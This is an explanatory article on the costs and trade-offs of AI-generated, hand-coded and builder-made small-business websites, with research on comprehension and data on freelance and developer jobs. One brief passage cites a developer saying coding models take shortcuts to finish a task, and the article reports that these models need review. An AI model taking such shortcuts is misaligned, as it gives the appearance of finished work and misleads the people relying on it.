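A small business usually needs one website, so the relevant cost is the total over the years that site stays online. A generated site costs less than a hand-coded one if the money saved on building it exceeds the extra cost of checking it, maintaining it and recovering when it fails. This is usually true for a few static pages. For a site that holds customer records, changing one assumption can reverse the answer, and a website builder may be cheaper than either.

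### Which costs to count

Malo and colleagues list these costs in order to compare building software with buying it. If monthly costs stay constant, their formula for building is:

cost = B + V + M + T × (h + m) + p × L

B is the cost of writing the software, V the cost of checking it and M the cost of moving existing data into it. The owner also pays h for hosting and m for upkeep each month for T months. The last term is the chance of a failure, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. B and V include the fees for the model that writes and tests the code. After that, the owner pays model fees only if the site uses a model while it runs, as a site with a chatbot does.

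The formula also works for comparing two ways of building. A generated shop and a hand-coded one can run on the same kind of server and need the same customer list, so hosting and data moving roughly cancel out. Generation is then cheaper if:

saving on building > extra checking + (extra upkeep per month × months) + (extra chance of failure × loss)

Only the extra amounts count, because hand-coded sites also need checking and upkeep, and they fail too.

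Malo and colleagues present their formula as a list of things to measure and give no estimates. They describe a proper test, which would set an acceptance standard before the agent starts and then record model charges, human time and later maintenance. They have not run this test, so the worked cases below rest on assumptions.

### Two sites over three years

All the inputs are assumptions. The first case is a five-page site for the bakery, with no customer accounts. The second is the hairdresser's booking site, which stores customer records. The third column adds a $1,000 security review to the second case.

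| Over 36 months | Five-page site | Booking site | Booking site with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on building | $3,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Extra checking | $400 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Extra upkeep | $720 ($20 a month) | $2,160 ($60 a month) | $2,160 ($60 a month) |
| Extra expected loss | $50 (5% of $1,000) | $4,000 (10% of $40,000) | $800 (2% of $40,000) |
| Total extra cost | $1,170 | $9,160 | $6,960 |
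| Cheaper option | Generation, by $1,830 | Hand-coding, by $1,160 | Generation, by $1,040 |

The review makes such a difference because the possible loss is large. Each percentage point of risk adds $400 to the expected cost, so a $1,000 review pays for itself if it removes at least 2.5 points. Generation costs less than hand-coding only if the review removes more than that, bringing the extra risk below 4.6%. A review that cut the risk only to 6% would be worth buying, but hand-coding would still be $560 cheaper.

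The owner of a hand-coded site could also buy a review. If the review cut that site's risk from 5% to 2%, it would be worth $1,200 and cost $1,000, which would reduce the generated site's cost advantage from $1,040 to $840.

The answer also depends on how long the site runs. With the review, the generated booking site's cost advantage shrinks by $60 a month, so it becomes the more expensive option after about 53 months, or sooner if the risk of a leak keeps adding up. The generated five-page site would keep its advantage for more than ten years.

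### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the two options cost the same.

| Assumption | Five-page site: assumed | Five-page site: break-even | Booking site, no review: assumed | Booking site, no review: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on building | $3,000 | $1,170 | $8,000 | $9,160 |
| Extra checking | $400 | $2,230 | $3,000 | $1,840 |
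| Extra upkeep per month | $20 | $71 | $60 | $28 |
| Extra chance of failure | 5% | none | 10% | 7.1% |
| Loss from a failure | $1,000 | $37,600 | $40,000 | $28,400 |

For the five-page site, the generated version would cost less even if it were certain to fail, because the loss is only $1,000. The result depends more on the saving, which can't exceed what a developer would have charged. GreenGeeks' *AI Website Builder vs Hand Coding*, published by a web host that sells its own AI builder, puts a simple brochure site at $500 to $2,500 and reports quotes of $300 to $500 for a coded single page. On these assumptions, an owner with a $1,000 quote for all five pages should take it. Some of the cheap quotes probably depend on developers using AI, in which case the owner is buying generated code that a professional has looked at.

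For the booking site, the same page supports the opposite adjustment. It lists a full online shop or web application at $10,000 to $30,000, so the saving could easily be more than $9,160. The generated site would then cost less than the hand-coded one, even without a review.

Models are getting cheaper, as advocates of generated websites often point out. According to Malo and colleagues, the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. But once generating a site costs a few dollars, further price cuts barely change the comparison with hand-coding. The disagreement is mainly over the costs of checking the site, maintaining it and dealing with failures.

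**Checking.** GreenGeeks gives a median rate of $85 an hour for US freelance developers. At that rate, the assumed $3,000 buys about 35 hours of work and the $400 buys fewer than five. An experienced programmer can check a site much faster than the hairdresser can, and many of the people who report low costs are experienced programmers. Owners who do their own checking also tend to count their hours as free.

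**Upkeep.** Advocates reply that agents will make a generated site cheaper to maintain than a hand-coded one, which would make the extra upkeep negative. If the generated booking site costs $40 a month less to maintain, rather than $60 more, the total extra cost falls to $5,560 and the generated site is $2,440 cheaper overall, even without review.

However, an agent can also maintain code that a person wrote. If both owners use one, the extra upkeep is closer to zero, and the generated site costs $1,000 less. Hand-coding would then be cheaper only if generated code cost noticeably more to change even when an agent makes the changes. Studies of agents maintaining their own code provide some evidence for this, but they measured failed changes, and a failure rate is hard to convert into a monthly cost such as $28 or $60.

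Whether a generated booking site costs less than a hand-coded one depends on whether its extra risk of failure is 10% or 7%, and nobody has measured that risk precisely enough to tell. The scans of live sites counted weaknesses but not the losses that followed, and they did not include matched hand-coded sites for comparison. Any confident claim that the generated site costs less, or more, is therefore based mostly on a guess about this risk.

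An expected loss of $4,000 is also an average that no owner pays. If the extra risk is 10%, one more owner in ten loses $40,000, which could close a hairdresser's business, so a cautious owner might reasonably pay more than $4,000 to avoid it. The formula leaves out harm to other people that the owner doesn't pay for, such as a customer's allergy notes becoming public. Malo and colleagues include a further adjustment for things that are hard to price, such as control and trust, and it can favour either choice.

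### Upkeep that nobody planned

Upkeep is often needed all at once, even though a monthly figure makes it look regular. Brent Roose's *Artifical Debt* (2026) describes a call from a cousin who had vibe coded a web application for a local basketball club a year earlier. It had stopped working two days before an important game, which, as far as Roose understood, could not go ahead without it. The cousin had no idea how to repair it, and prompting had not helped. Roose, a professional programmer, refused to debug an unfamiliar application against a deadline and could only suggest trying another agent.

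Roose doesn't say why the application broke or whether the club got it working. Club software written by a volunteer also breaks, often after the volunteer has left. But the cousin's position was worse in one respect, because the person who made the application was still there and couldn't explain it.

GreenGeeks reports a similar case in which a customer of a subscription software company replaced the product with its own AI-generated version. The customer returned after six months because nobody had kept the replacement up to date and its maker could not fully explain the code.

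The five-page site's $20 a month comes to $720 over three years, or about eight and a half hours of a freelancer's time at the median rate. One emergency could take that long, particularly if the freelancer has to read the whole site first. An owner can reduce that risk by finding someone willing to handle emergencies, and asking what they would charge, before anything breaks.

### What a website builder costs

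Instead of generating or hand-coding a website, most small businesses can use a website builder or a hosted content management system. Wix's published prices for November 2026 are $17 a month for its Light plan and $29 for Core, before tax, if the customer pays for a year at once. Customer accounts, payments and bookings require Core or a higher plan, according to Wix's *Premium Plan Overview*.

Pow's *How Much Does A Squarespace Website Cost?* lists October 2026 prices of $19 for the Basic plan and $29 for the Core plan, both with annual billing. A business that takes appointments may need a separate subscription to Acuity Scheduling.

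G2's *WordPress.com Pricing Overview* from April 2026 lists WordPress.com, a hosted version of WordPress, at $4 a month for the Personal plan and $25 a month for Business. These appear to be the rates for annual billing, since CostBench's *All WordPress.com Plans & Pricing* lists Business at $25 a month billed annually and $40 billed monthly.

| Service | Plan for a few pages | Cost over 36 months | Plan that could take bookings | Cost over 36 months |
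|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wix | Light, $17 | $612 | Core, $29 | $1,044 |
| Squarespace | Basic, $19 | $684 | Core, $29 | $1,044, plus any scheduling subscription |
| WordPress.com | Personal, $4 | $144 | Business, $25 | $900, plus any paid booking plugin |

All of these include hosting. The generated five-page site had extra costs of $1,170 before hosting. Wix Light costs $558 less than that, which leaves $558 to cover the owner's time and any checking the Wix site needs. The gap is much larger for bookings, where Wix Core costs $1,044 and the generated site with its review costs at least $6,960. Generating or hand-coding a booking system would make financial sense only if the hairdresser wanted something quite unusual. GreenGeeks says hosted builders do badly at jobs such as rentals and payments split between several parties.

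The list price doesn't include every cost. Squarespace takes 2% of ordinary sales on its Basic plan and nothing on Core, so a shop that sells more than $500 a month saves money on Core, the more expensive plan. Pow calculates that Core is about $50 a month cheaper at $3,000 in monthly sales. Card processing fees are extra, but a generated or hand-coded shop would pay those as well. Providers can also raise their prices, and an increase that Wix announced applied to renewals as well as new customers. Even if the price of Wix's Light plan rose by 10% a year, three years would cost only about $675.

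An owner can also install WordPress on a rented server. In *How Much Does It Cost to Build a Website?*, a 2025 guide on Squarespace's website, Purchase estimates that hosting costs $3 to $50 a month but maintenance costs $75 to $15,000 a year. Squarespace sells a hosted alternative, so it has no reason to make self-hosting look cheap. The wide range is still plausible, because somebody has to install the updates that a hosted service would handle.

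### Who can edit, move and repair the site

With a builder, the owner edits pages on screen and can give a few other people access. Wix allows two collaborators on its Light plan and five on Core. Changing the opening hours on a hand-coded site means editing HTML or paying someone to do it, unless the developer set up a content management system. On a generated site, the owner can ask for the change in a sentence but then has to check that nothing else changed. GreenGeeks suggests asking who will be editing the site in its seventh month, since many small businesses plan to do their own updates but later stop.

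Website builders are weakest when the owner wants to move a site elsewhere. Wix says that customers own their content but that their sites have to run on Wix's servers. Customers can restore earlier versions within Wix, but as of July 2026 Wix offered no way to back up a site outside it. Squarespace's *Exporting your site*, a help page archived in 2021, describes an export file meant for WordPress that contains only some of the site's content.

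WordPress is more portable. According to instructions from the University of Georgia, an owner can export all of a site's content to a file and load it into any other WordPress site. Brown University's *WordPress Export/Import* adds that the file leaves out plugins and other customisations. The bakery's cake descriptions would survive a move, but the hairdresser should test whether the bookings would too.

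The owner of hand-coded files can put them on almost any server. The same is true of generated code if the tool releases it, as Lovable does by copying it to GitHub. The database, login service and payment account may still need to be moved separately, and M in the formula covers that work.

Malo and colleagues count lock-in as part of the cost of buying, and it can change which option costs less. If an owner has a 20% chance of leaving Wix within three years and a new five-page site would cost $3,000, the expected cost of leaving is $600. That brings Wix Light to $1,212, slightly more than the generated site's $1,170. But AI generation can also reduce the cost of leaving. If an agent could rebuild the pages and the owner spent $400 on checking them, the expected cost would be $80. Moving customer records would still be expensive, as would keeping the site's place in search results, which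 requires redirecting each old address to its new one.

When a site breaks, a website builder's customer can contact the provider. Wix includes round-the-clock support on every paid plan. Automattic's *WordPress.com Hosting Plans Breakdown* lists the same for the Business plan, along with continuous backups, one-click restoring and malware removal. This support covers the provider's own service and is unlikely to cover a faulty plugin from another company. The owner of a hand-coded site depends on its developer still being available. The owner of a generated site can ask the agent to fix the problem and, if that fails, look for a developer willing to read the code.

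Wix now also sells a combination called Wix Headless, in which an AI tool such as Claude Code builds the pages that visitors see, while Wix keeps the bookings, products and members and can supply ready-made pages for checkout and booking. According to Wix's developer documentation, an existing customer can move the public pages to another host, but the data and business functions stay with Wix. Leaving the customer records with Wix would remove much of the hairdresser's $4,000 expected loss, but the generated pages would still need checking.

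## What are the arguments for writing a website by hand?

People who still write websites by hand mostly give reasons other than price, such as wanting to understand the site, keep it simple or take pride in it. Some distrust AI tools. The argument about understanding has the best evidence, because several 2026 experiments found that people know less about a program when AI writes it for them. But that understanding helps a business only if the owner wrote the site or can still reach the person who did.

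### Understanding and cognitive debt

Someone who has written a page by hand knows why each part is there. If the bakery's contact form stops sending messages, the person who coded it can guess where to look, but an owner who had an AI generate it wouldn't know where to start.

Researchers call this missing knowledge cognitive debt. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can have tidy code that nobody can explain. Storey describes a student team that built a product during a course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

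*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) applies the term "cognitive debt" to individuals, defining it as understanding too little of a system to do a particular task. By that definition, a baker who only changes the opening hours on a website has little cognitive debt.

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a finished version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. Participants did not know about this task in advance.

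Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Prompting and checking therefore gave them some understanding, but less than writing did. A program took about 14 and a half minutes to produce with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes by hand, while searching for faults took only 30 seconds longer in the chatbot code. It would take about 20 such searches to cancel out the time saved. The bigger drawback was that participants missed more faults, 20% instead of 11.5%.

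Two other experiments tested people without AI after they had worked with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them, and let half of them use an assistant based on GPT-4o. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 computing students write short C programs with ChatGPT or an ordinary web search.

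| Experiment | Test afterwards | Score after working without AI | Score after working with AI | What AI gained at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Find faults in one's own code | 88.5% | 80% | About 10 minutes per program |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the new library | 67% | 50% | About 2 minutes, which could be chance |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall details 48 hours later | 52% | 39% | Code that scored 89% instead of 69% |

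Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap on questions about debugging. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, suggests that the developers without AI learned from running into and solving more errors. Five participants in the Java experiment similarly said they knew where to look because of their own earlier mistakes. In the C experiment, the ChatGPT users already remembered less immediately after the task, and both groups then forgot at about the same rate, so the gap arose while the students were writing.

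The experiment closest to building a website is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computing students built a browser game. Half used an agent that edited the files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did little better than the chatbot users, although they had started from better code.

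Not every experiment found this loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a larger trial in which 452 students in Munich did a Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor or with neither. A knowledge test taken without AI showed that the three groups had learned about the same amount. All these experiments used short exercises, and the longest delay before a test was 48 hours. A bakery may go a year without changing its site, and nobody has measured how much of a hand-coder's advantage remains by then.

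Advocates of generation can answer that owners never understood a hired developer's code either. Storey similarly points out that teams have never needed any one person to understand a whole system. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, add the condition that someone else must be able to supply the missing knowledge when the team needs it. The bakery meets that condition only while it can reach its developer. After that, hand-coding gives the owner little advantage.

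The owner could also ask a model to explain the code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people with AI help understood code no better than people without it. Scores were high in both groups, though, so the material may have been too easy to show a benefit.

### A small page that lasts

In Go Make Things' *Web dev craftsmanship*, the web developer Chris Ferdinandi complains that people put hundreds of React components into a site instead of learning HTML. A page for the bakery can be as short as this:

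```html
<!doctype html>
<html lang="en">
<meta charset="utf-8">
<meta name="viewport" content="width=device-width">
<title>Mill Street Bakery</title>
<style>body { max-width: 40em; margin: auto; font: 1.1em sans-serif }</style>
<h1>Mill Street Bakery</h1>
<p>Open Tuesday to Sunday, 7:00 to 15:00.</p>
<p>Call <a href="tel:+15550100">555 0100</a> to order a cake.</p>
</html>
```

If a hand-written page uses no library or database, its owner has nothing to update, and browsers will probably still display it in 20 years, as they still display pages from the 1990s. Changing a React page is more work because it requires working copies of the library and the tools that build the page, and both change over the years.

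The benefits of a simple page are a weak reason to write it by hand, because a model can also produce a single HTML file with no JavaScript or libraries if the owner asks for one. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argues that simple AI-built pages even make the web safer, because each one replaces a WordPress site that a contractor would have set up and then neglected.

The owner has to know to ask for a small page, and then check the result. One participant in the browser game experiment submitted a site with features the agent had added that the task didn't require. Agent users with shorter JavaScript files also understood their code better, so a small page is worth insisting on even when a model writes it.

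Another reply is that developers rarely choose tools for their efficiency. A developer notes on the blog alexop that early web frameworks were slower than hand-crafted HTML, but people adopted them anyway because they saved work. This argument is stronger for large applications than for a ten-line page, where a framework saves little work.

### Craft and a paid market

Jeffrey Zeldman, a designer and longtime campaigner for web standards, predicts that once generated sites are the norm, "luxe companies will pay large dollars for bespoke ...". Judis, a freelance front-end developer, quotes the prediction and hopes that it comes true. Similar markets exist in other trades. Some customers still pay for tailored suits when factories make cheaper ones, and Ferdinandi likewise compares handmade sites to bespoke suits and generated sites to fast fashion.

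The weak point is that visitors see a site's design but not who typed its code. thoughtbot's *Your vibe coded website is going to get you fined* shows what agencies already sell. The agency redesigned a vibe-coded site for a professional services business and published before-and-after videos. Its selling point is a human designer, who can draw an original page and have an agent write the HTML. Buyers are therefore more likely to pay a premium for distinctive design than for hand-typed code. The exception would be buyers who value how a site is made, as people who buy mechanical watches do.

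Most businesses want a site that takes orders or brings in customers, and they accepted standard designs long before AI. Pootlepress' *Is the Craft of Writing CSS About to Die?* (2025) lists Dreamweaver and FrontPage, early programs for building pages with little code, then ready-made styles such as Bootstrap, and later no-code builders. Nobody has yet shown that generated sites look more alike than sites made from templates. Not everyone who hand-coded the early web defends the practice, either. The designer and author Christina Wodtke, quoted in Willison (2025), describes these early coders as happily vibe coding.

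Ferdinandi also concedes in *On craft and the web* (Go Make Things) that a factory can use good materials and a craftsman can do bad work, so handwork doesn't guarantee quality.

Some people enjoy writing code by hand, which is reason enough to do it for a personal site. In *I hand-write 0% of my code. I miss it*, Casel (2026) is excited about building with AI but misses being deep in one hard problem late at night. Seven participants in the Java experiment said they avoid AI when they code as a hobby or to learn something new.

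### Two experienced sceptics

James Bennett, who wrote *Let’s talk about LLMs*, bases the case on an argument from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks distinguished the difficulty of deciding exactly what software should do from the difficulty of expressing it in code. Faster coding reduces only the second, so the total gain has a ceiling:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent on coding)

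Brooks suggested allotting one sixth of a project's time to coding. Even if a model reduced that to nothing, the project would go only 1.2 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require coding to take up nine tenths of the time. Bennett's work is mostly finding out what clients want, planning, testing and reviewing. Ruby on Rails could already generate the skeleton of an application 20 years ago.

The formula is sound, but it doesn't favour hand-coding, since a gain of 1.2 times is still an improvement. It also assumes that models help only with coding, but releases increased among developers with interactive agents, which suggests that models help with later stages too.

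Bennett's warning about non-programmers is more relevant to the bakery. Bennett argues that advocates contradict themselves when they say that using a model well takes practice and technical knowledge, and also that anyone can now build software. Both can be true for different jobs, because a page of opening hours needs far less skill than an online shop. But Bennett's worst case is an owner who gets something that seems to work and discovers the problem much later, and the scans of prompt-built sites found thousands of databases in that condition.

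Professionals can miss such problems too. Bennett describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild the web framework Next.js and had AI agents review the changes. The first public version couldn't run even the default Next.js application, and an outside report described serious security problems. The team had copied the original tests feature by feature and left out one that checked whether part of the system failed safely.

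Evan Merz worked at Meta until May 2026 and now works at another large technology company. Merz (2026), in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, complains of shallow tests, needless complexity and reviewers who skim because changes arrive too fast. One of the best programmers on Merz's team at Meta tried to add code that changed a page's appearance with JavaScript when the mouse moved over it, where one line of CSS would do. On the bakery's site, the two versions might look like this:

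```css
.order-button:hover { background: #5a3a22; }
```

```js
document.querySelectorAll(".order-button").forEach((button) => {
  button.addEventListener("mouseenter", () => { button.style.background = "#5a3a22"; });
  button.addEventListener("mouseleave", () => { button.style.background = ""; });
});
```

Both versions darken the button, but the JavaScript one misses any button that the page adds later, and someone who changes the shop's colours in the stylesheet will overlook the JavaScript. Merz also says that incidents become more frequent and take longer to fix as companies rely on agents, but gives no counts. That claim concerns large services with many developers, so it is weak evidence about a five-page site. Merz now generates all of their own code, because their new employer expects it.

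### Developers who have stopped typing

Other experienced developers stopped writing code by choice. Nakazawa had written a game called Athena Crisis by hand and had no time to work on it. OpenAI's Codex, running in a loop, fixed 70 bugs in it, added features and wrote tests. Nakazawa now considers agents' code at least as good as their own hand-written code, and says the work takes minutes instead of weeks. The 70 fixes also show that a skilled person's hand-written code can contain many bugs. But Nakazawa knew the code well and could judge the fixes, while an owner who can't program could not.

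In *I no longer write code anymore*, Brody describes using agents even for tiny edits. When a reviewer asked to change a `<div>` to a proper `<button>`, Brody had an agent do it, partly because a person might forget to add a label that screen readers need. Since Brody uses agents for all new code, an agent may well have written the faulty `<div>` that the reviewer caught.

Danjou contradicts Bennett in *So I Will Never Write Code Again*, saying that the bottleneck was typing, never thinking. Both may be right about their own work. A developer who spends the day with clients gains less from a model than one who has a long list of well-understood changes to make.

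### Directing and reading generated code

Some developers take a middle position and practise agentic programming, directing a model and reading the code it writes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* found that experienced developers like working with agents and use their own expertise to control them. Kartones (2026), in *Coding Is No Longer My Main Skill*, calls the models of January 2026 proficient but still reviews their code because they take shortcuts to finish a task. The developer behind iximiuz, a site for learning about servers, estimates that agents lose about 90% of their usefulness if they can't run the software and test their changes.

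This position combines the advocates' point that typing code has little value in itself with the hand-coders' point that someone has to understand the code. The experiments suggest that people can keep much of that understanding by reading the code carefully. In the browser game study, agent users who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits without examining them. However, the careful readers also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the average for the students who wrote their own code.

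Having to explain the code may help more. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), beginners built a program and then had to repair it without AI. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), 18 of the 26 who had built it without AI succeeded (69%), compared with 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely (23%). Beginners who had to explain the AI's code while building had a success rate 38 percentage points higher than those who used AI freely, or about 61%, close to the rate without AI.

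Hand-coding may also teach people to read code critically. Treese writes in *Are We Becoming AI Managers Instead of Developers?* that the ability to spot generated code that looks reasonable but solves the wrong problem comes from years of personal mistakes. A developer who has always used agents may have fewer such mistakes to draw on.

Even an owner who doesn't program can take this middle position with a page as small as the bakery's ten-line one. They can ask the model what each line does, change the opening hours by hand and see what happens.

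## Is generated code displacing web developers?

AI is probably taking small, simple jobs away from freelance developers, but there is much weaker evidence that it has reduced overall demand for web developers. Advertisements for US software jobs were already falling steeply before ChatGPT appeared, and government statisticians still expect the number of web developers to grow slowly.

The argument that generated code displaces web developers has four steps: models can build a website, people use them to build one, the result replaces something they would have paid for, and developers therefore get less work. Each step can be true without the next one being true. If a bakery owner would never have paid for a website, no developer loses work when the owner generates one. If a hairdresser turns down a freelancer's quote and generates the site instead, the freelancer loses that job, but may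 still be as busy as before if other business owners want more ambitious sites.

Models can build a site with a few static pages. GreenGeeks estimates that a usable five-page site takes about 15 minutes to generate and several hours of the owner's time, while a freelancer working from a template takes two to six weeks. Shops and booking systems are harder, but Malo and colleagues calculate from METR's data that the length of task agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR estimated that a model released in April 2026 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours with a 50% success rate, but only 3.1-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. An owner who can't recognise a failed attempt needs a success rate of at least 80%.

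### How much more people are building

Programmers publish reusable code in bundles called packages. Malo and colleagues compared the growth in new packages before ChatGPT, between ChatGPT and the first coding agents, and since those agents appeared.

| Yearly growth in new packages | Before December 2022 | December 2022 to January 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
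| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

Growth on PyPI has only returned to its old rate, while growth on crates.io is far above its old rate. The timing doesn't closely match the arrival of agents either. Of the turning points the researchers tested, August 2024, half a year before agents arrived, fits PyPI best, and August 2025 fits crates.io best.

Developers uploaded code to public GitHub projects 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a typical yearly rise of 15%. The number of new public repositories rose by 67% over twelve months. In September 2026, 16.46 million public commits credited an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, and Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. Credit lines are optional, so that count also depends on developers' settings and habits.

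People are almost certainly building more software, but these counts are a poor guide to websites. They include abandoned experiments and miss any site whose owner keeps the code private, as most customers of a prompt-based builder would probably want to.

### Skipped purchases and rising software sales

Surveys from 2026 suggest that some organisations now build software they used to buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped buying at least one program or feature because coding agents let it make its own.

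Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* reports a similar figure. Of the 817 customers and builders Retool surveyed, 35% had already replaced at least one subscription product with custom-built software. Retool sells a tool for building internal software, and its sample consists of people who build software, so the figure is probably too high for businesses in general.

In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 respondents who build tools in-house said what those tools were for. Malo and colleagues report that 77.3% built small scripts and 63.0% built tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor.

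US national accounts show a growing share for packaged software. The packaged and in-house shares below come from Malo and colleagues, and the middle row is the remainder.

| Share of US private software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software written by outside firms | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software that firms write in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

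These results are compatible because they measure different things. The McKinsey question counts organisations that skipped at least one purchase, while the national accounts measure spending. Suppose 100 companies each buy 50 software products a year, and 32 of them skip one. Total purchases fall from 5,000 to 4,968, a 0.64% drop that a small price rise would offset in the spending figures. The 18.6% is a share of developers, not companies, and many in-house tools do jobs that no vendor ever sold a product for.

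Firms could also build much more software in-house without changing the in-house share, because the accounts value this software by what firms pay their developers. If two developers who earn $200,000 between them build nine tools a year instead of three, the accounts still record $200,000.

For web developers, the custom row matters most because it most closely matches an agency building a site for a client. Its share fell by 2.6 percentage points, which is consistent with some displacement. But a share can fall while the amount of money rises, and packaged software could have gained for reasons unrelated to AI.

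A lost software sale is also different from a lost developer job. The McKinsey and Retool questions are about products, such as a subscription to a project-planning tool. A company that cancels the subscription and builds its own version needs somebody to specify, check and maintain it, so the vendor's loss can create more work for the company's own developers. A bakery that generates its website, by contrast, has no developers to take on that work.

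### Small jobs on freelance marketplaces

Freelance marketplaces are closer to the bakery's choice, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs. Fiverr and Upwork are two of the largest. Malo and colleagues report that in the second quarter of 2026, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier and Upwork had 4.1% fewer active clients. Fiverr's decline steepened to 25.8% in the third quarter.

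The buyers who remain spend more. The figures below come from Edgeman's *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), Upwork's prepared remarks (2026), and, for Upwork's revenue, FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Fiverr | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | −15.8% | −8% |
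| Spending per active buyer or client | +12.9%, to $373 | +8%, to $5,418 |
| Growth in larger jobs | Programming projects of $1,000 or more grew by around 15% | Contracts of $100,000 or more grew by 7% |

Fiverr has 25.8% fewer buyers, and although each spends 12.9% more on average, total spending is down about 16%. The larger projects have not made up for the small ones that disappeared.

Demand for simple freelance work has fallen most. CTech (2026) attributes Fiverr's second-quarter decline mainly to basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming, where customers increasingly use AI tools instead of hiring. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. Upwork's managers have also said that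 AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less, and the article gives simple website changes as a typical example.

AI could also reduce a marketplace's sales without doing any freelancer's work. People who ask an AI assistant for recommendations click on fewer search results, and both companies say fewer clients find them as a result. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors that the company has "a funnel problem" and not a talent problem. Kaufman has a reason to prefer that explanation, because it is easier to find new ways to attract customers than to revive demand for work that AI does almost for free. A client who never reaches Fiverr may also have hired a local developer instead.

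Lost search traffic doesn't easily explain why the simplest jobs fell fastest, though. A platform that loses visitors should lose all kinds of work, so comparing different kinds of work on the same platform gives better evidence of AI's effect than the platform's total. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), whom Malo and colleagues cite, made such a comparison and found that demand for freelance work that is easier to automate weakened relative to work that needs manual skills.

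"Entry-level programming" covers more than websites, so these figures can't give a rate for web development. But a freelancer who mostly builds five-page sites for a few hundred dollars works in the fastest-shrinking part of the market.

### Developer jobs

Indeed job postings for US software developers have fallen far from their 2022 peak. The index below sets February 2020 at 100. Its January 2025 value is calculated from the 16% rise that Malo and colleagues report since that month.

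| Date | Index of software developer postings |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 233.9 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 142.5 |
| January 2025 | about 67.5 |
| October 2026 | 78.3 |

Postings lost 166 index points between the peak and January 2025, about 91 of them before ChatGPT's release. The later fall was larger in percentage terms, at 53% compared with 39% before the release. The timing therefore doesn't rule out AI as a cause, but chatbots in 2023 and 2024 were much worse at programming than today's agents, and Malo and colleagues point to interest rates and US tax rules on software development as other possible causes. Postings have risen since January 2025, as agents spread, which is hard to reconcile with agents simply replacing developers. They are still low compared with the index for all jobs, which stands at 104.

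Web developers are a small part of that market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers* counts 87,400 web developer jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects 90,600 in 2035, a rise of 4%. The bureau projects 3% growth across all occupations and 6% across computer occupations. It expects more work for web developers mainly because of the growth of online retail, but warns that AI may slow job growth by making developers more productive and letting people in other jobs do basic web tasks.

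This is a projection, not a measurement of what AI has done. The figures also poorly reflect work on the cheapest websites, because a US bakery can use a marketplace such as Fiverr to hire a freelancer in another country, and no US statistic changes if that freelancer loses the job.

Any displacement would probably show up in hiring before total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 13,600 openings a year for web developers and digital designers together, but only about 1,100 come from growth. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation. An employer who uses AI agents can shrink a team without dismissing anybody by leaving vacated posts empty, which leaves fewer openings for people trying to enter the trade.

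There are signs that generated code is displacing developers. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of job advertisements by Westby, Modestino and Cheng, which found a weaker market for junior software roles. Advertisements also respond to general hiring conditions, and firms that are cutting costs often cut junior posts first, so AI may explain only part of the weakness. But the weaker market matches the fall in entry-level projects on Upwork, and with fewer junior jobs and projects, fewer people will learn to spot bad code by writing code themselves.

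### What websites run on

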